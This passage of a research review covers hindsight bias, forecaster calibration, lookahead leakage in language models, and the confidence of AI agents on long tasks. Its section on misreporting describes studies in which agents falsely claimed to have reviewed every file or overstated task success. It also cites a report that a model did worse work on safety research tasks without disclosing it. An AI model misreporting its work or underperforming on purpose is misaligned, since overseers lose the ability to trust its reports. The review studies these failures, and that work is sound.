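The difference is borderline statistically significant, and the comparison has other weaknesses. The 84% counts one class of 41 students twice, once for each trip. The researchers compared different classes instead of randomly assigning students to short or long waits, and some of those who waited longest replied by post. For events that students believed had not happened, the share of students showing the bias instead fell, from 64% to 51%. These figures also count only how many students erred in the expected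 direction, so they can't show whether the typical error became larger.

Tetlock's political experts made forecasts over several years. *Expert Political judgment*, a summary of Tetlock's book on the project, reports that many of them claimed to have given higher probabilities to what happened than they actually had. The bias was weaker among "foxes", who draw on many different ideas, than among "hedgehogs", who explain most events with one big idea. This extends the finding from students to professionals, but it doesn't show that the experts' memories got worse with longer delays.

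Foxes also learned more from surprises, changing their views by about 59% of the amount that probability theory required, compared with 19% for hedgehogs. Misremembering a forecast may have made it easier to avoid changing a view. But attachment to a favourite theory could cause both the misremembering and the reluctance to change, in which case better memory alone would not have made the hedgehogs more willing to learn.

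### Does hindsight raise later confidence?

The last step, from hindsight bias to overconfidence, is the least certain. In 1990, the psychologists Hawkins and Hastie wrote that hindsight effects "undoubtedly contribute to overconfidence". A 1993 study by Dawson and colleagues seemed to illustrate this. Physicians estimated the results of a heart test from other signs, and the more experienced ones were more confident but no more accurate. Physicians normally saw the results of such tests without first writing down a prediction, so they may have felt each time that they would have got it right.

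Silverstein (2025) set out to test that speculative explanation in *Hindsight and Numeric Confidence*. In the first of the two main studies, 842 online participants had five seconds to choose the larger of two quantities, such as 25% of 30 or 10% of 70. They practised on either 8 or 25 problems. One group practised in hindsight, seeing the correct answer marked and then saying which one they would have picked. Another group chose first and then saw the answer. The third group chose but never saw the answers.

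The hindsight training produced hindsight bias. People in that group said they would have got 86% of the practice problems right, while people in the other two groups got 75% right. Everyone then predicted their score on a test of 45 similar problems. The table shows these predictions, how far they were from the actual scores, and what people expected when asked about another such test a week later.

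| Practice | Expected score | Expected minus actual score (points) | Change in confidence after 25 problems (points) | Expected score a week later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hindsight | 64% | −11 | +2 | 60% |
| Choice, then answer | 66% | −10 | +2 | 66% |
| Choice, no answer | 56% | −18 | −7 | 56% |

Hindsight practice left people more confident than practice without answers, but no more confident than ordinary practice with feedback. The eight-point gap between the hindsight group and the group without answers arose mainly because the group without answers lost confidence, while the hindsight group's confidence had barely changed after 25 problems. Silverstein suggests that the time limit may have made people without answers doubt themselves.

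The comparison with ordinary feedback is more informative because both groups saw the correct answers. If false feelings of success had raised confidence, the hindsight group should have become more confident than the group that sometimes learned it was wrong. All three groups were underconfident, so the hindsight group's higher expectations were closer to the truth than those of people who never saw an answer.

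A pilot study had suggested that confidence might build up with repeated hindsight. In the hindsight group, it had fallen by 4 points after 8 problems but risen by 7 points after 25. The larger study didn't confirm this. A week later, the hindsight group's expectations were no longer significantly higher than those of the group without answers, while people who had received ordinary feedback remained as confident as before.

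Silverstein's second study tested 199 students in person and compared just two conditions, hindsight practice and ordinary feedback. This time the hindsight group ended up less confident than the feedback group. It expected to score 53%, about the same as before practice, while the feedback group's expectations rose by 8 points to 60%. The hindsight group again showed hindsight bias, because it thought it would have got 83% of the practice problems right, while the feedback group got 75%.

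Hindsight practice seemed to weaken the link between confidence and ability. In the feedback group, students who scored 10 points higher on the test had expected to score about 10 points higher, compared with only about 4 points higher in the hindsight group. The hindsight group's confidence ratings after each test answer also had a worse Brier score (0.21 compared with 0.18), although the groups were about equally underconfident. The first study found no such difference in Brier scores.

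Emotion may help explain these results. Students in the hindsight group felt less pleased about being right and less unhappy about being wrong. Those who felt worse about their practice mistakes were later better at telling their right answers from their wrong ones. Silverstein suggests that hindsight has two opposing effects on confidence, because it makes people think they would have done well but gives them less pleasure from success. This came from correlations within the experiment, so it is weaker evidence than the comparisons between randomly assigned groups.

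These studies weaken the textbook claim, but they do not fully test the explanation involving late feedback. The hindsight group made no forecasts during practice, so the studies could not test the effect of forgetting them. Answers appeared at once or within seconds, and the one-week follow-up measured how long the effects of practice lasted, not the effect of waiting for an outcome. The task was also timed arithmetic, on which people were underconfident from the start. Silverstein suspects that hindsight could still raise confidence on tasks where people don't start out underconfident.

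Other experiments that Silverstein reviews fit the textbook claim better. In one from 2011, people who had the answers in front of them during a test expected to do better on a later test without answers. In another, from 1988, business students predicted how investments would perform. Some saw the outcome, and it influenced their predictions even though they tried to ignore it. They still thought their method was sound and saw no need to change it. Huffman and colleagues' overconfident managers, who remembered their past results as better than they were, are the closest match to a forecaster with a faulty memory, but confident people may simply remember their successes better.

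### Hindsight as a by-product of learning

Some psychologists see hindsight bias as a side effect of updating knowledge, which is useful. Hoffrage, Hertwig and Gigerenzer argued in 2000 that people update their knowledge when they learn an outcome, then use it to reconstruct any earlier judgments they can't recall. On this account, people sometimes misstate their past opinions but keep the information they need for their next decision.

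Fischhoff and Beyth give an example in which it is correct to update a probability after learning an outcome. An urn contains an unknown mix of red and blue balls, and the first four draws produce two of each. The chance that the fifth ball is blue is 50%. If it is blue, the chance that the sixth is blue rises to about 57%, assuming that every mix was equally likely at the start and each ball goes back into the urn. Someone who only wants to predict the sixth ball can safely forget the earlier 50%.

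Checking calibration, however, requires the probability that the person stated at the time. A forecaster who said 50% but remembers saying 57% can use 57% for the next draw, but needs the original 50% to judge the last forecast. Over many forecasts, such a person could keep learning about the subject without finding out that their forecasts are too extreme. Silverstein cites a 1989 experiment in which feedback both increased hindsight bias and helped people tell easy problems from hard ones. This resembles Stone and Opel's finding that learning about a subject can improve discrimination without improving calibration.

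Fischhoff and Beyth doubted that updated knowledge is all a learner needs, partly because people's updated probabilities are often wrong too. Fischhoff's *Fifty Years of Hindsight Bias Research* (2025) traces the bias to people not realising how much an event has changed their view of the world. On that account, updating does no harm in itself, but people who don't notice they have updated underestimate how much they still have to learn.

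### Writing the probability down

The simplest remedy is for forecasters to write down each probability with its date and look it up once the outcome is known, so they don't have to reconstruct it from memory. Training people to resist hindsight bias seems less promising, since Guilbault and colleagues found that the bias was no smaller in studies that tried to reduce it.

The online essay *Hindsight bias* recommends keeping records and quotes Fischhoff's 1982 warning that people who underestimate past surprises subject their beliefs to "inordinately weak tests". The advice is sensible, but the essay offers no experiment showing that people who keep records become better calibrated.

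Fischhoff and Beyth's results suggest that writing down a forecast is not enough to prevent hindsight bias if the forecaster can't see it again. The researchers also asked people who had made no forecasts what they would have predicted before Nixon's trips. These people showed roughly the same bias as those who had written down probabilities and handed them in.

A useful record also needs to state exactly what would count as the event happening. The students often disagreed with one another, and with press reports, about what had happened on Nixon's trips. If the question is vague, a forecaster who has the original number can still misjudge the result by reinterpreting the forecast.

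Recording the probability given in a forecast can also keep the forecaster from learning the wrong lesson. Fischhoff and Beyth describe someone who gave an event a 30% chance, was unprepared when it happened, and later remembered the forecast as 50%. This person might decide to prepare better for events with a 50% chance, then be unprepared again when the next event they rate at 30% happens. If they had the original forecast, they could see that events they consider fairly unlikely also deserve preparation.

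Keeping a record of forecasts doesn't make people correct their confidence. The Good Judgment Project's volunteers became no better calibrated over the years despite regular scores, and Sieck and Arkes's participants barely improved after seeing a chart of their own record. Writing down probabilities solves the problem of forgetting them, which matters most when outcomes take years to arrive. Forecasters still have to count how often their 80% forecasts came true and adjust the next ones.

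### Language models that have already seen the outcome

A language model offers an unusual way around hindsight bias. A person can't unlearn who won a war, but a user can start a new conversation with the model and leave the outcome out of the question. If nothing else has revealed the outcome, the answer should be close to the one the model would have given beforehand. *Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (2026) applies a similar idea to other biases and to sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. Asking for more than one estimate is less dependable, according to *Multi-Estimate Elicitation Does Not Uniformly Debias Language Model Judgments* (2026).

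Starting a new conversation doesn't remove a model's knowledge of an outcome that was in its training data. Researchers often test models by asking them to "forecast" past events, because they can check the answers immediately. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* (2025) gives an example from finance. The training text may include both news of a company's loan announcement and a later article about the jump in its share price. When a researcher shows the model the announcement and asks what will happen to the shares, the model may repeat the outcome it has memorised.

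Lookahead bias, or leakage, occurs when a model is asked to forecast an event whose outcome is in its training data. It differs from hindsight bias in people. Fischhoff and Beyth's students misremembered real forecasts they had made, whereas the model has never made a real forecast of the event, so there is no original probability to recover. Telling it to answer as if the year were 1988 resembles the instruction in Fischhoff's second experiment, which people could not follow.

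Leakage can make a model look better calibrated than it is. Suppose a model has memorised the answers to half of a set of past questions. It gives those answers 95% confidence and is always right. On the other half it states 80% confidence and is right 70% of the time. Its average confidence across all the questions is 87.5% and its accuracy is 85%, so it appears overconfident by only 2.5 points. On questions about the future, whose answers it can't have memorised, it would be overconfident by 10 points.

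Researchers have begun to build tests for leakage. *Detecting Lookahead Bias in LLM Forecasts* proposes a measure called lookahead propensity. *HindsightBench* (2026) audits models for stored knowledge of outcomes when they make decisions set at a past date. The audit doesn't need access to a model's internal workings, so outsiders can apply it to commercial models.

Another approach is to train models only on text written before a chosen date. *HindsightBench* cites several such projects, including DatedGPT. A model trained only on text from before 1988 could in principle answer Tetlock's questions about nuclear weapons, and researchers could score its 25-year forecasts the same day. But there is far less text from before 1988 than is available now, so the model would probably be a weaker forecaster than current ones. Findings about its calibration might therefore not apply to them.

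The safest test is to ask current models about events that haven't happened yet, as ForecastBench does. The outcome can't leak, and the computer stores the original probability exactly. But researchers have to wait as long for the outcomes as they would with human forecasters, and by the time a five-year question is settled, newer models will probably have replaced the one that answered it.

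## AI agents' confidence during long tasks

Researchers can check much of an AI agent's work within minutes, by running tests on its code or comparing its answer with a known one. They can therefore collect thousands of outcomes without waiting years for events to happen. The difficulty comes from the length of the tasks, since an agent may take dozens of steps before it gets a single result.

Researchers usually measure an agent's confidence by asking it for a number from 0 to 100, either at each step or at the end. They can also estimate confidence from token probabilities. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and calculates a probability for each one. The average probability over a step measures how predictable the text was to the model.

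*Agentic Confidence Calibration* (Zhang, Xiong and Wu, 2026) compared these methods. On graduate-level science questions, the ECE was 0.45 for stated confidence, 0.42 for token probabilities from the last step and 0.41 for token probabilities from the whole run. All three had an AUROC between 0.59 and 0.65, so they didn't separate right answers from wrong ones well either. Token probabilities can be as high for a fluent wrong answer as for a right one. They are also unavailable for many commercial models, so measurements of these models mostly rely on stated confidence.

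A user deciding whether to let an agent continue needs to know how likely the whole task is to succeed, not just the current step.

### Research agents halfway and at the end

Li and colleagues tested five open-weight (publicly downloadable) models, with 27 billion to a trillion parameters, on 646 questions from three benchmarks. BrowseComp and its Chinese counterpart, BrowseComp-zh, require long web searches for obscure facts, and Humanity's Last Exam (HLE) contains expert-level questions in many subjects. Each model tried each question eight times, for a total of about 25,800 attempts of up to 80 tool calls each.

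| Point in the run | Average confidence | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Halfway | 77% | 31% | 0.46 | 0.60 |
| End | 65% | 31% | 0.34 | 0.85 |

At both points, the ECE equals the gap between average confidence and the success rate, so the agents weren't underconfident in any confidence band. By the end, they could tell their successes from their failures fairly well, but their confidence was still far too high.

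The AUROC figures cover runs of at least 11 steps. AUROC was still below 0.70 when runs were 90% complete, so a lot of the useful information came at the very end. Token probabilities did worse than stated confidence. Combining five signals didn't help at any point, and using the lowest confidence stated so far raised AUROC at the halfway point only from 0.60 to 0.62.

If a developer stopped every run with confidence below 80% at the halfway point, they would catch 62% of the failures, but 32% of the stopped runs would have succeeded. If they instead applied the same threshold at the end, they would catch 46% of the failures, and 5% of the flagged runs would be successes. Li and colleagues also found that, for a similar number of steps, restarting low-confidence runs after they finished gave more correct answers than making agents pause and reflect midway.

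The halfway ECE is hard to interpret because Li and colleagues asked for confidence "that this step will yield high-value, relevant information", not for the chance of answering correctly. An agent could rightly be 77% sure of finding something relevant during a task that it had a 31% chance of completing. The wording probably matters less at the end, when finding the right information and answering the question are almost the same thing. The final ECE of 0.34 is therefore better evidence of overconfidence.

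The weak discrimination at halfway depends less on the wording. Using one model and two benchmarks, Li and colleagues tried two other wordings, which asked about the chance of eventually reaching the right answer by continuing along the current path. AUROC again stayed low until near the end. But neither wording measured the agent's confidence that it would succeed by any route.

### When an agent changes direction

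Agents often abandon one line of search for another, which Li and colleagues call path switching. The agent that had to identify a headmaster switched paths twice. It first searched for headmasters who became ambassadors, then for headmasters whose students had won a Nobel Prize, and then combined the two clues. Its confidence was lowest at the second switch, and stopping it there would have ended the search one step before it opened the page about the right man.

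Li and colleagues counted switches by searching for phrases such as "let me try a different approach". When they checked 200 runs by hand, almost every switch they had detected was real, but they had missed about a quarter of the actual switches. The table includes TerminalBench, a set of command-line tasks they used for comparison.

| Benchmark | Average steps | Success rate | Runs with a switch | Switches per run |
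|---|---|---|---|---|
| BrowseComp | 31.6 | 32% | 87% | 8.5 |
| BrowseComp-zh | 20.7 | 50% | 70% | 4.7 |
| HLE | 13.5 | 34% | 37% | 1.3 |
| TerminalBench | – | – | 50% | 2.1 |

Confidence predicted correctness better after the last switch than before it. The correlation between the two stayed below 0.15 in the five steps before the switch and was between 0.3 and 0.5 five steps after it. Li and colleagues found the same change among hard, medium and easy questions in one model's runs on BrowseComp. On the hard questions, for example, AUROC rose from 0.49 just before the last switch to 0.74 five steps after it.

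This fits the idea that early confidence is about searches the agent later abandons. But the steps after the last switch also come later in the run, when the agent has read more, so confidence might have become just as informative by then even if the agent had never changed direction. A better test would compare runs at the same point, some in which the agent later changes direction and some in which it doesn't.

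The comparison with TerminalBench also shows that the number of times agents switch paths can't fully explain why their early confidence is a poor guide. Halfway through the TerminalBench tasks, three models had AUROCs between 0.66 and 0.78, higher than is typical of the research tasks. Li and colleagues suggest that commands change files and so make it harder to abandon a path. But agents switched less often on HLE than on TerminalBench, and their early confidence on HLE was still a poor guide.

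Some of the missing information was already in the runs. Li and colleagues had another model read the first half of one agent's BrowseComp runs and look for signs of trouble, such as repeated failed searches. Its assessments had an AUROC of 0.68, compared with 0.56 for the agent's own confidence. Unpredictable changes of direction can't explain that difference, because both were predicting the same outcomes.

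### Coding agents that gain or lose confidence

An agent's confidence doesn't always fall as it works. In *Do Large Language Models Know What They Are Capable Of?*, Barkan, Black and Sourbut (2025) gave ten OpenAI and Claude models 499 software tasks, with up to 70 tool calls per task. After every call, they asked the model how likely it was to eventually succeed. All the Claude Sonnet models became more overconfident as they worked, and only GPT-4o became much less overconfident.

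The Sonnet models quickly became more confident on tasks they went on to complete, so their AUROC rose at first. Their confidence then slowly rose on the tasks they failed too, and AUROC fell below its starting level. Only four of the ten models were significantly better at telling success from failure after submitting their work than after their first step. Models that reasoned at length before acting did no better than the others.

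Kaddour, Patel and colleagues (2026) found in *Agentic Uncertainty Reveals Agentic Overconfidence* that confidence mostly fell during the work. They used three newer models on 100 harder software tasks and had a separate copy of each model make the estimates. The copy saw only the task and the existing code before the work began, the attempt so far during the work, and the finished code change afterwards.

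| Model | Before | 25% done | 50% done | 75% done | After | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 70% | 67% | 63% | 47% | 73% | 35% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99% | 87% | 80% | 67% | 77% | 22% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 64% | 58% | 37% | 17% | 61% | 27% |

GPT's calibration improved as its confidence fell, but confidence fell by about the same amount in successful and failed attempts, so the drop didn't come from recognising failure. Claude's average confidence went from ten points too high at the halfway point to ten points too low at 75%, while its AUROC stayed at 0.52. Niu and Harvey's inflation forecasters also became more cautious overall after feedback, without learning which forecasts to doubt.

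Confidence then jumped when the copy saw the finished code change. Kaddour and colleagues suggest that plausible-looking code reassured it. In one case, confidence was 45% before the work because the task required an exact setting name that the model might not know. Confidence rose to 82% after the copy saw a sensible-looking solution, but the solution failed. Across all three models, estimates made before the work had a slightly higher AUROC than those made afterwards, although with only 100 tasks the difference could be due to chance.

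When Kaddour and colleagues told the copy to look for bugs first, average confidence in the finished work fell to 61% for GPT, 62% for Gemini and 47% for Claude. GPT's estimates fell equally for good and bad code, so the instruction made it more cautious but no better at telling the two apart. Gemini's and Claude's estimates fell more for bad code, but the difference was not significant.

The two studies show that an agent's confidence can rise or fall during the same kind of task, so a single measurement partway through a run can make the agent look overconfident, calibrated or underconfident. They don't show what causes the change, because they differ in their models, tasks and whether the working agent judged itself.

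### Search engines and code interpreters

The tools an agent uses may also affect its confidence. Xuan, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *The Confidence Dichotomy*, compared web search, which gathers evidence, with a code interpreter, which can verify a calculation by running it. They tested one small model in three forms: without tools, with instructions for using a tool, and after training to use it. The table shows the model's average confidence in its answers to questions that all three forms got wrong.

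| Questions | No tool | Tool, instructions only | Tool, after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Facts (Natural Questions), search | 88% | 90% | 95% |
| Facts (HotpotQA), search | 86% | 91% | 97% |
| Mathematics (AIME 2024), code | 97% | 92% | 87% |
| Mathematics (MATH-500), code | 97% | 91% | 89% |

Agents became more confident in wrong answers when they used search and less confident when they used the code interpreter. Xuan and colleagues attribute this to the feedback each tool gives. Faulty code often produces an error message, whereas a search nearly always returns something, even if irrelevant. An agent may then treat having searched as evidence that its answer is right. Commands also return errors, which could help explain why TerminalBench agents' confidence was more informative halfway through.

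The experiment doesn't isolate the effect of the tool, because search was used only for facts and code only for mathematics. The model also started out more confident about mathematics, so its confidence could drop further. Confidence in wrong answers is also only a partial measure of calibration. On the AIME 2024 problems, the trained agent with the code interpreter still had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.69, about the same as the trained search agent's 0.70 on HotpotQA. The code agent's ECE was 0.15 on the easier MATH-500 problems.

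A better search tool can reduce overconfidence just by making the answers more accurate. On another set of factual questions, the trained search agent answered 35% correctly using a 2018 copy of Wikipedia and had an ECE of 0.61. With commercial web search it answered 76% correctly, so even 100% confidence in every answer would have been only 24 points too high on average.

### Separating length from difficulty

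Long tasks are usually harder, and agents look overconfident on hard tasks if their confidence stays the same. *Confidence Reasoning Graphs* (King, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues, 2026) shows this with GPT-5.6 Sol, a leading closed model. The model read finished runs by three other models and stated the chance that each run had succeeded.

| Benchmark | Type of task | Success rate | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
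| SWE-Bench Verified | Software repair | 73% | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| SkillsBench | Long tasks using specialised skills | 49% | 0.46 | 0.54 |
| EnterpriseOps-Gym | Office work with many tools | 39% | 0.58 | 0.50 |

If all the calibration error was overconfidence, GPT-5.6 Sol's average confidence was about 93%, 95% and 97% on the three benchmarks, so nearly all the difference in ECE came from its success rate. Zhang and colleagues found a similar pattern without very long tasks. The ECE of stated confidence was 0.12 on simple factual questions, 0.45 on the science questions and 0.66 on HLE.

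A confidence measure can also have a low ECE without distinguishing successes from failures. King and colleagues tested a measure based on token probabilities on SWE-Bench Verified. Its confidence averaged 69%, close to the 73% success rate, and its ECE was only 0.10. But its AUROC was 0.47, no better than guessing, which makes it much like forecaster B, who always states the base rate.

Comparing two of the three research benchmarks, BrowseComp and HLE, roughly controls for difficulty. Agents succeeded about equally often on both, but took more than twice as many steps on BrowseComp. At the end of a run, the average AUROC across Li and colleagues' five models was 0.89 on BrowseComp and 0.79 on HLE. So longer runs didn't prevent good discrimination at the end, although the questions also differ in kind. Li and colleagues report ECE only for all three benchmarks together, so calibration can't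 be compared in the same way.

Comparing long and short runs of the same task wouldn't show whether length causes overconfidence, because failures can make a run longer. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) notes that repeated failures can turn a task that needs 20 operations into one that takes 80. If agents were more overconfident in the longer runs, that might only reflect the failures that had lengthened them.

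Comparing tasks by the time people need for them avoids this problem, but *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that such comparisons can't separate a change in risk during a task from differences between tasks. Suppose half of all tasks carry a 1% risk of failure per minute and the other half 10%. The average risk in the first minute is 5.5%. After 20 minutes, most of the attempts that haven't failed are at the safer tasks, so the average risk has fallen to about 2.2%, although no task has become safer. An agent would therefore be wrong to become more confident during a risky task just because attempts that last 20 minutes usually succeed.

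Differences between tasks can also inflate AUROC. Suppose an agent succeeds 90% of the time on easy tasks and 10% of the time on an equal number of hard ones. If it knows which tasks are hard but can't tell a good attempt from a bad one, its AUROC is still 0.90. *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?* separates these two abilities by comparing attempts at the same task. Even after training, the paper's agent was much better at recognising hard tasks than at telling which of its attempts would succeed.

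Longer tasks are still more likely to fail, because small risks compound over many steps. Mittal (2026), in *How Fast Do Agents Rot?*, found that the drop in success depended on the number of steps rather than on the amount of text the agent had to keep track of. It is less clear whether length also harms calibration. A direct test would vary the number of steps while keeping the success rate the same, for instance by making each step easier in longer tasks.

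### Misjudging and misreporting

An agent that fails a task after giving itself a 90% chance of success may have misjudged the task, but if it also claims to have read every file when its log shows that it didn't, it has misreported its work. Anyone with the log can establish the misreporting without testing the finished product, because the contradicting evidence was available when the agent wrote its report.

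In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents*, Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues (2026) measured misreporting by asking twelve models to review sets of files, such as the code of a payments service. All the files fitted within the amount of text each model could handle at once. Agents missed at least one file in 68% of the 1,140 runs, even though reading one distinctive line counted as reading a file, and 80% of the reports on those runs were misleading. The table shows four of the models and the overall result.

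| Model | Read from every file | Admitted the gap | Didn't mention it | Claimed a full review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| All twelve | 32% | 13% | 19% | 36% |

Agents that falsely claimed to have done a full review missed defects planted in the files about 1.8 times as often as agents that had read from every file.

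Errors in agents' reports on their own work tend to exaggerate success. *AgentSWE* (2026) compared agents' final reports on building and improving other agents with the records of their work. The records contradicted nine reports, all of which claimed that the work was complete, and none of the 21 that admitted partial completion or failure. In this small sample, admissions of a problem were therefore more credible than claims of success. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of 339 disputed claims overstated success. The study included only claims that an agent had retracted after a user challenged them, so it can't show how often agents overstate success.

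An agent may give a false report without intending to deceive, because it has lost track of what it read or repeated a mistaken claim from another agent it delegated work to. Smyth and colleagues deliberately leave intention out of their definition. In November 2026, OpenAI reported that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research tasks without disclosing it.

An agent that states 90% confidence might act on a different probability, which makes calibration harder to measure. Barkan and colleagues checked for this by offering models paid coding tasks with a penalty for failure. The models accepted or declined tasks roughly as their stated probabilities implied, given some aversion to risk. At least in that setting, the models seem to have misjudged their chances rather than merely overstated them.

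Sincere miscalibration and dishonesty in a final report need different remedies, because correcting one wouldn't correct the other. A user can detect the false claim about the files immediately by checking the log, but would need the outcomes of many tasks to learn that 90% was too high.

### Where the comparison with people fails

People misremember how confident they were, but a computer can store every confidence estimate an agent states. The agent may not use this record, though. Smyth and colleagues' agents had evidence of what they had read and still described it wrongly.

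Researchers can also repeat an agent's task, which they can't do with most events that people forecast. An agent can try the same question eight times from the same starting point. If it states 70% confidence each time and succeeds twice, its confidence was almost certainly too high for that question, because a true 70% chance would produce two or fewer successes only about 1% of the time.

People tend to underestimate how long their tasks will take. In *AgentTime* (2026), however, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 mostly overestimated how long they would need for 222 tasks. Their estimates were typically off by a factor of 3.8 for GPT-5.6 Sol, 2.9 for GPT-6 Astra and 2.6 for Fable 5.1. General optimism about their own work would have made the estimates too short, so it can't be the only cause of agents' overconfidence.

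The biggest difference between agents and forecasters is in the feedback they get. A forecaster who waits ten years for a result can still learn from it, but an agent in everyday use often never receives one. A user may find a bug a month later and fix it without telling the agent. Even if the user tells it, the information is normally lost when the conversation ends unless someone saves it or trains the model on it.

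Prompt feedback within a conversation doesn't reliably correct overconfidence either. Barkan and colleagues offered each model nine coding tasks in a row, chosen so that it had a 50% chance of succeeding at each, and told it the result of every task it accepted. By the ninth offer, all the models still expected to succeed more than half the time. Claude Sonnet 3.5 learned to accept only about half the tasks, but its stated confidence fell much less than its acceptance rate. GPT-4.1's acceptance rate and confidence barely changed.

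Nine results are weak evidence, since a success rate estimated from them has a standard error of about 17 percentage points when the true rate is 50%. Models also got no feedback on tasks they declined, just as Hogarth's manager sees only the people who were hired. But Niu and Harvey's participants became less overconfident after two results, so the small number of results alone doesn't explain why some models hardly changed.

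## Training AI agents to predict their own success

Telling a model its results during a conversation did little to correct its confidence, but training can change the model itself. Reinforcement learning for language models commonly gives a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lucky guess then gets the same reward as a well-founded answer, and the model is not penalized for claiming certainty.

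Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, made the stated confidence count too. Their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), asks for an answer and a confidence *q*, and pays

reward = *Y* − (*q* − *Y*)²

where *Y* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The penalty is the Brier score. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the expected reward is

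*p* − *p*(1 − *p*) − (*q* − *p*)² = *p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best confidence to report is therefore *p*, which gives an expected reward of *p*². Because *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. Under the logarithmic score, the model could do better by giving a wrong answer on purpose. An answer with a 50% chance of being right, reported with 50% confidence, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average, while a deliberately wrong answer reported with 0% confidence would earn 0.

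Damani and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on 20,000 questions from HotpotQA, which require combining facts from several paragraphs. They removed some of the relevant paragraphs so that the correct answer would often be uncertain.

| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC | ECE on six other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 40% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.40 |
| Ordinary reward | 63% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 0.46 |
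| Ordinary reward, separate confidence model | 63% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 0.24 |
| RLCR | 62% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 0.21 |

The ordinary model was wrong 37% of the time and had an ECE of 0.37, about what it would be if the model claimed near certainty about every answer. RLCR removed almost all of this calibration error with little loss of accuracy, but much of it returned on unfamiliar benchmarks. A second model trained only to judge the ordinary model's answers did nearly as well. When Damani and colleagues instead just prompted the ordinary model to reason about its uncertainty before stating its confidence, its ECE was still 0.34.

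### One outcome for dozens of statements

Each answer in that experiment had its own outcome, whereas an agent that states its confidence at every step gets one outcome for dozens of statements. In *Can an Agent Learn to Predict Its Own Failure?*, Ashutosh Hathidara extended the Brier reward to this case:

1. The agent attempts the same task six times. At every step it writes an action and its confidence that the attempt will eventually succeed.
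2. Each attempt ends in success (*Y* = 1) or failure (*Y* = 0), and every step in the attempt inherits that label.
3. Each step earns 1 − (*c* − *Y*)² for its stated confidence *c*.
4. The training algorithm, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), compares each attempt's outcome and each step's reward with the averages for the group. It then makes the model more likely to repeat whatever did better than average.

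Because this reward is 1 minus the Brier score, a step earns the most on average when *c* equals the attempt's chance of success, given what the agent has observed so far. Suppose two of the six attempts succeed. An agent that outputs 80% at every step earns 0.96 per step in the successes and 0.36 in the failures, or 0.56 on average if the attempts are equally long. An agent that always outputs 33% averages 0.78. To earn more, its confidence must be higher in the attempts that succeed than in those that fail.

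Fifty labelled steps from one attempt provide only one independent outcome, because they all have the same label. The correlation ρ between the labels is 1, so the effective number of outcomes is 50 / (1 + 49) = 1. Suppose a researcher records 20 attempts of 50 steps each by an agent that succeeds 30% of the time. The standard error of the success rate, based on 20 outcomes, is about 10 percentage points. Treating the 1,000 labels as independent would wrongly give 1.4 points.

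Counting steps also gives long attempts more weight. Hathidara's untrained agent succeeded in 20% of its attempts, but only 5.7% of its steps came from successful attempts, which implies that failed attempts were about four times as long on average. Its confidence should therefore have averaged 20% at the first step and 5.7% across all steps.

### Learning the base rate

Hathidara trained a 7-billion-parameter model on ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household tasks. Four versions of the reward combined the Brier term with a small bonus, either for keeping confidence near 50% or for varying it within a group. A control version rewarded only correct formatting.

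| Reward | Mean confidence | ECE, all steps | ECE, first three steps | AUROC, first three steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 48% | 0.419 | 0.277 | 0.69 |
| Formatting only | 47% | 0.429 | 0.290 | 0.71 |
| Brier, bonus near 50% | 16% | 0.115 | 0.051 | 0.76 |
| Same, successes and failures weighted equally | 16% | 0.114 | 0.054 | 0.77 |
| Brier, bonus for variety | 9% | 0.054 | 0.116 | 0.79 |
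| Same, successes and failures weighted equally | 8% | 0.053 | 0.133 | 0.74 |

ECE fell from 0.42 to below 0.12 in all four versions, mostly because the agents learned the base rate. An agent that predicted the base rate of 5.7% at every step would have an ECE near zero and a Brier score of 0.054. Training lowered the agents' Brier scores from 0.250 to between 0.044 and 0.054.

The overall ECE also hid an error at the start of attempts. Of the four versions, the two with the lowest ECE across all steps had the highest ECE over the first three steps. They stated about 10% confidence on those early steps, but about 20% of them led to success.

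The reward encouraged some of the remaining overconfidence. With the bonus for staying near 50%, an agent earns the most by stating 18% confidence on a step with a 5% chance of success. The stated confidence of the agent trained this way averaged 16%.

Discrimination improved less. Among the 10% of early steps with the highest confidence, the share that led to success rose from 49% to between 56% and 66%. The agents completed about as many tasks as before.

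### Hard tasks and failing attempts

An agent could seem to predict failure just by tracking how long it has been working. Hathidara checked for this in a separate experiment with models trained on recorded attempts in three simulated environments. A simple formula predicted success from the step's position and the length of the agent's output, without using the agent's confidence. The table shows AUROC.

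| Environment | Confidence, untrained | Confidence, trained | Position and length only | Trained confidence, adjusted for position and length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 0.52 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.63 |
| TextWorld (text adventures) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.86 | 0.68 |
| WebShop (online shopping) | 0.46 | 0.85 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

The formula predicted success better than the trained agent's confidence did in two of the three environments. Some of what the agent had learned remained after the adjustment, most clearly on WebShop. But that result depends on only about 20 steps from successful attempts, and steps from the same attempt share an outcome.

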